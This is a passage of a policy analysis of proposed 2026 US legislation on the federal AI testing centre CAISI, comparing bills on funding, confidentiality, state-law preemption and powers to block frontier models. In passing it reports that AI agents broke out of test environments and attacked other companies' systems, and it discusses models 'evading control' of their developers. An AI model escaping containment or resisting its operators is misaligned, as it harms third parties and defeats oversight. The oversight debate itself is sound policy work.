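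On the other hand, some British bodies have influence because they are independent. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, began in 2010 without a statute and received one the following year. The act requires it to publish forecasts at least twice a year and gives it complete discretion over how it makes them. Chancellors cannot easily ignore the forecasts, because investors and Parliament expect the Budget to be based on them. The office's influence comes from a specific legal duty and a fixed place in the budget process, and the published outline of Kyle's plan for the AI institute included neither.

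Closeness to the prime minister also helps only as much as the prime minister cares about the subject. Burnham chose to publish the directors' letter in November. A successor who found such a warning inconvenient could keep it private, and the directors would have no statute to cite if they objected.

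## The bills of 2026 and how a mandate could be made to last

Members of Congress tried again in 2026 to give the US institute a statute. Some bills would codify it roughly as it is, a tester and adviser with no power over companies. Three others would give a body in the Commerce Department authority over frontier models, including the power to keep a dangerous one off the market. None had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will control the next Congress.

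### Codifying the institute as it is

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, who had sponsored the House bill of 2024, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Sponsors circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. One section of the 269-page draft would write CAISI into law under the name Lutnick gave it. That section draws on a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3952), according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

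The draft would give CAISI's director 27 duties. Several closely follow the 2024 Senate bill. One of these is work on detecting and labelling AI-generated content, which Lutnick had dropped. Other duties, such as keeping a list of occupations for which the country should train workers, have little to do with testing models.

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) is much shorter and has advanced further. The House science committee approved it 29 to 0 in late June, working from a replacement text. That text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials, though one line at the end still uses the old name.

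| Subject | H.R. 9363, committee substitute | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named in the centre's duties | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The same, plus threats to energy security |
| Duty to test | Director "shall" evaluate American and foreign systems; no number or deadline | The same |
| Access to unreleased models | By voluntary agreement | No power to demand a model, but large developers must report incidents and undergo outside audits |
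| Publication | Optional for evaluations | No duty for evaluations; periodic summaries of audit findings |
| Director | Commerce secretary appoints; must be qualified; no fixed term | Commerce secretary appoints; no fixed term |
| Protection from dismissal | None | None |
| Authorized funding | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus optional fees |
| Sunset clause | Five years | Three years |
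| Location | NIST, with an optional study of moving it | Commerce Department, with no requirement to stay in NIST |

The last row is important because the bills treat CAISI's place in government differently. The Institute for Law & AI reads the Great American draft as moving CAISI out of NIST and giving it a quasi-regulatory role, because CAISI would license the private auditors and review their reports. H.R. 9363 keeps the centre in NIST and provides only that the commerce secretary "may" study whether to move it elsewhere in the department or make it an agency of its own. A secretary who preferred a small centre inside NIST could choose not to do the study.

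### The $20 million

Hardly anyone on the committee defended the figure. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of 15 on technical experts hired outside the normal federal process. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans, according to the House Science Committee.

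Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher sum but wanted to authorize CAISI "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", Roll Call reported. He did not name the obstacle, but it was most likely the House Republican leadership's policy on scheduling votes, which has generally required any bill that authorizes new spending to cut or end another authorization of the same size. To authorize $100 million a year, the sponsors would have had to find another $80 million of authorizations to cut, and those programmes would have had defenders. The policy also favours end dates, which may be one reason for the sunset clause.

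If that explanation is right, the ceiling is temporary, because it comes from the majority party's own guidelines. The party's leaders can waive them, and Democrats will set their own in January. $20 million is still twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, though Congress could raise the centre's authorization without raising its budget.

The draft's fees could help CAISI more than the authorization. The director could charge large developers and licensed auditors enough to cover the centre's costs, and spend the money "without further appropriation". That would protect CAISI if Congress lost interest, but the director could still choose to charge nothing. Relying on fees would also make the centre dependent on the companies it assesses.

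### Would these texts make Lutnick's mission permanent?

The mission Lutnick set in 2025 combined testing for security risks with competing against foreign developers and opposing foreign regulation. Both texts would put the testing and the competition into law. H.R. 9363 would require the director to compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries and the centre to support continued American leadership in AI. The substitute does not contain the word "safety".

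But neither text requires the centre to oppose other countries' rules. H.R. 9363 would let the director share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries, and the Great American draft would require coordination with similar institutes. A later director could drop Lutnick's campaign against foreign regulation without breaching either text. Both also name radiological and nuclear threats, which Lutnick had left out.

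The two differ most on loss of control. The substitute for H.R. 9363 does not mention it, but the committee then adopted three amendments on related subjects by voice vote. One directed CAISI to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own, another called for standards for AI agents, and the third added research on interpretability. The amendments show that members of both parties would accept work in this area under a less contentious name, although none requires testing whether a model resists its operators.

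The Great American draft defines "catastrophic risk" to include a model "evading control" of its developer or user, if that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition determines what developers must manage and auditors must check, but it would not require CAISI to test for loss of control. CAISI would deal with that risk mainly by licensing the auditors and reading their reports.

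"Permanent" is therefore too strong a word. Under H.R. 9363 the director may evaluate any system he considers relevant and take any other action needed to measure AI risks, so a willing director could start testing for loss of control at once. The bill would set a minimum that resembles Lutnick's mission more than Biden's and let later governments add to it. Both texts would also expire. If Congress passed them early in 2027, H.R. 9363 would last until early 2032, but the Great American section would lapse early in 2030, about a year after the next president takes office, when a new government is most likely to be reviewing what it inherited.

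The confidentiality clause, which is nearly the same in both texts, would be harder for a later government to work around. Information that a company gives CAISI could not become public without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate that company's related activities. The restriction would not cover results on Chinese models that anyone can download. It might cover results on an unreleased American model, since the company could argue that they derive from what it supplied. A director might therefore need American companies' permission to publish findings on their models.

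The same clause could weaken enforcement within the Great American draft. CAISI would receive audit reports and refer violations to the attorney general, but a developer could argue that the clause forbids using the reports against it. Congress could fix this with one sentence exempting the audits.

### Bills with power over companies

In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's provisions on frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the energy and commerce committee and the science committee on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), each of the largest developers would have to retain a licensed private verifier that could access the developer's unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent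 catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service's *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text* (2026). Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate the next day, Targeted News Service reported. Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican formally backing any of the three proposals.

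The table follows the comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Subject | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Summary published | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| Who tests or verifies | Private organisations | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
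| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act deals more directly with loss of control than any other bill of 2026. It is the only one that would have government staff test models, both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases the model. The Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

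The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If Trump signed it in early 2027, they would start in the second half of 2028, in the last months of his term.

None of the three bills has an obvious way to pass before the session ends. Supporters of the 2024 bills tried to attach them to the annual defence bill, but Hashim and colleagues mention no plan to attach any of these to this year's. H.R. 9363 would be easier to add, but in June Obernolte was still waiting to settle its funding before taking it to the floor.

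### Powers that a government need not use

How much a bill would let the government do is the wrong test of whether its mandate would last, because a power to block a model does not oblige anyone to use it. A commerce secretary who thought the danger exaggerated could leave the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth unused for years without breaking the law.

A better test is what happens when the government does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. If a hostile administration dismissed the reviewers, releases would stop, and some of the richest companies in the country would demand that the government rehire the reviewers. But the companies might also demand quick approvals with little testing, so licensing would be better at keeping the reviews in place than at keeping them thorough.

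OpenAI has proposed a framework with the opposite default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. An administration could make the requirement ineffective by understaffing CAISI, and no company would have a reason to complain.

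Binding powers also make it harder to protect a body's leaders from dismissal. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress might still be able to limit the president's power to fire someone who runs voluntary tests. An official who licenses auditors or approves releases plainly exercises executive power, so the president could almost certainly fire them at will. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge, according to Capitol Releases. Under secretaries normally need Senate confirmation, but that would not protect this one from dismissal.

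*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticised the July version of the bill for concentrating on the rules and neglecting the office that would implement them. H.R. 9363 has the opposite weakness, because it describes its centre carefully but does not require any company to deal with it.

### Clauses for the events of 2025 and 2026

Both codification bills contain language that could easily have prevented some of what happened to the institute. They would require any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes to include CAISI's director, and would let him send assessments directly to the National Security Council. In June 2026, such a clause would have given Chris Fall grounds to take part while officials decided what to do about Mythos and Fable. It would have helped less with conversations between the Treasury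 secretary and the White House chief of staff, which would not count as an interagency process. But the clause has almost no downside and would not stop a sympathetic president from doing more.

H.R. 9363 gives the secretary three months from enactment to appoint a director. The deadline covers only the first director, so the secretary could have left the post empty indefinitely after Fall resigned in July 2026. Congress could apply the three-month deadline to every vacancy and require the secretary to tell the committees why a director left. These rules would not have prevented Collin Burns's removal, but someone would have had to record the reason for it.

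Publication is harder to guarantee. H.R. 9363 would let the director decide whether to publish, which might have helped a director who wanted to resist the national cyber director's instruction to stop, but not one who feared dismissal. A firmer clause would require a public summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days, with sensitive methods in a classified annex for the committees. But as long as testing is voluntary, a company that knows the results will become public can decline the test. A duty to publish therefore works properly only if access for testing is also compulsory, which is one reason the modest bills leave it out.

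To stop a minister from dropping a subject, Congress would have to name that subject and require a definite amount of work on it, because courts rarely enforce a general duty. The evaluation clause in H.R. 9363 specifies no number or date, so CAISI could spend a year testing only cyber skills, ignore biology, and still comply.

One objection to a fixed list is that AI changes faster than Congress amends statutes. The Great American draft applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power would not be covered. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law and letting verifiers judge each developer's framework. Doing the work on a list also takes staff time. If Congress had required annual tests for five risks in 2024, a team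 with a $10 million budget might have had nobody free to study agents that escape from test environments.

Congress could avoid most of this by specifying the subjects to be evaluated and leaving the methods open. A statute could name biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats and loss of control, require at least one serious evaluation of each every year, and let the director add subjects but not remove them. H.R. 9363 already does something similar with the systems it covers, since the head of NIST, acting through CAISI's director, must publish a definition of them within 180 days and may update it. An administration willing to do the evaluations would lose little, while an unwilling one would have to carry them out and report on them, even if it did them badly.

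Fixing the centre's location has a bigger drawback. A clause that kept it in NIST would make it harder to repeat the autumn 2026 move to the White House, but would also stop a president who valued the work from bringing the centre closer to his own office, as Andy Burnham did with the British institute.

### State laws

Conflict over state laws has shaped the stronger bills more than any disagreement about testing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and that this had already brought Trahan considerable criticism. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper reports.

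In July, Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the override to cover only new state laws on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. By November, the override of stronger state laws was gone, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were calling their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

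This may be why Obernolte has not joined the new version. Republicans who want one national rule have little reason to support federal duties that add to California's and New York's without replacing them. H.R. 9363 mostly avoids the dispute because it imposes no duties on companies, although its confidentiality clause would stop states from regulating a company based on what the company told CAISI.

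### Codify now, or wait

The first argument for passing something like H.R. 9363 soon is that it has support in both parties. Nobody on the committee voted against it, whereas none of the stronger proposals has more than one Republican backer. The bill would also give the institute its own authorization for the first time and the director a claim to a place in White House discussions.

It would also help the stronger bills work later. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that compulsory evaluation has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that because no private market in independent assurance exists yet, the government must supply it first and gradually hand over to approved private firms. Both arguments favour building up the government's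 testers before relying on them. They also count against the revised FRONTIER and MONITOR acts, which would rely on private verifiers from the start.

People who would rather wait think Congress may act on this subject only once. In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, which created a demand for legislation that did not exist in 2024. If Congress responds with a $20 million centre that has no powers, leaders can say they have dealt with the problem. Democrats will also control the agenda and the committees from January, so supporters of a stronger bill could expect better terms than in December.

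Those terms depend on Trump, who can veto whatever Congress passes until January 2029, and on the Republican senators whose votes a bill would usually need. The White House may also reduce some of the pressure to legislate. Its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, which resembles the central requirement of the FRONTIER Act. But this instruction is an executive decision that the next president could drop, as Trump dropped Biden's reporting rule.

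Waiting has worked out badly so far. Supporters of the 2024 bills ran out of time that December, and the institute then spent two years under officials who could do almost anything with it. The strongest reason not to pass H.R. 9363 now is its ban on using companies' information to regulate them. A later Congress that wanted CAISI's tests to count in decisions about releasing models would have to repeal the ban over the companies' objections. If the sponsors removed the ban or limited it to trade secrets, passing the bill would do little harm to the stronger bills, and its sunset clause would give Congress a reason to return to the subject within five years.
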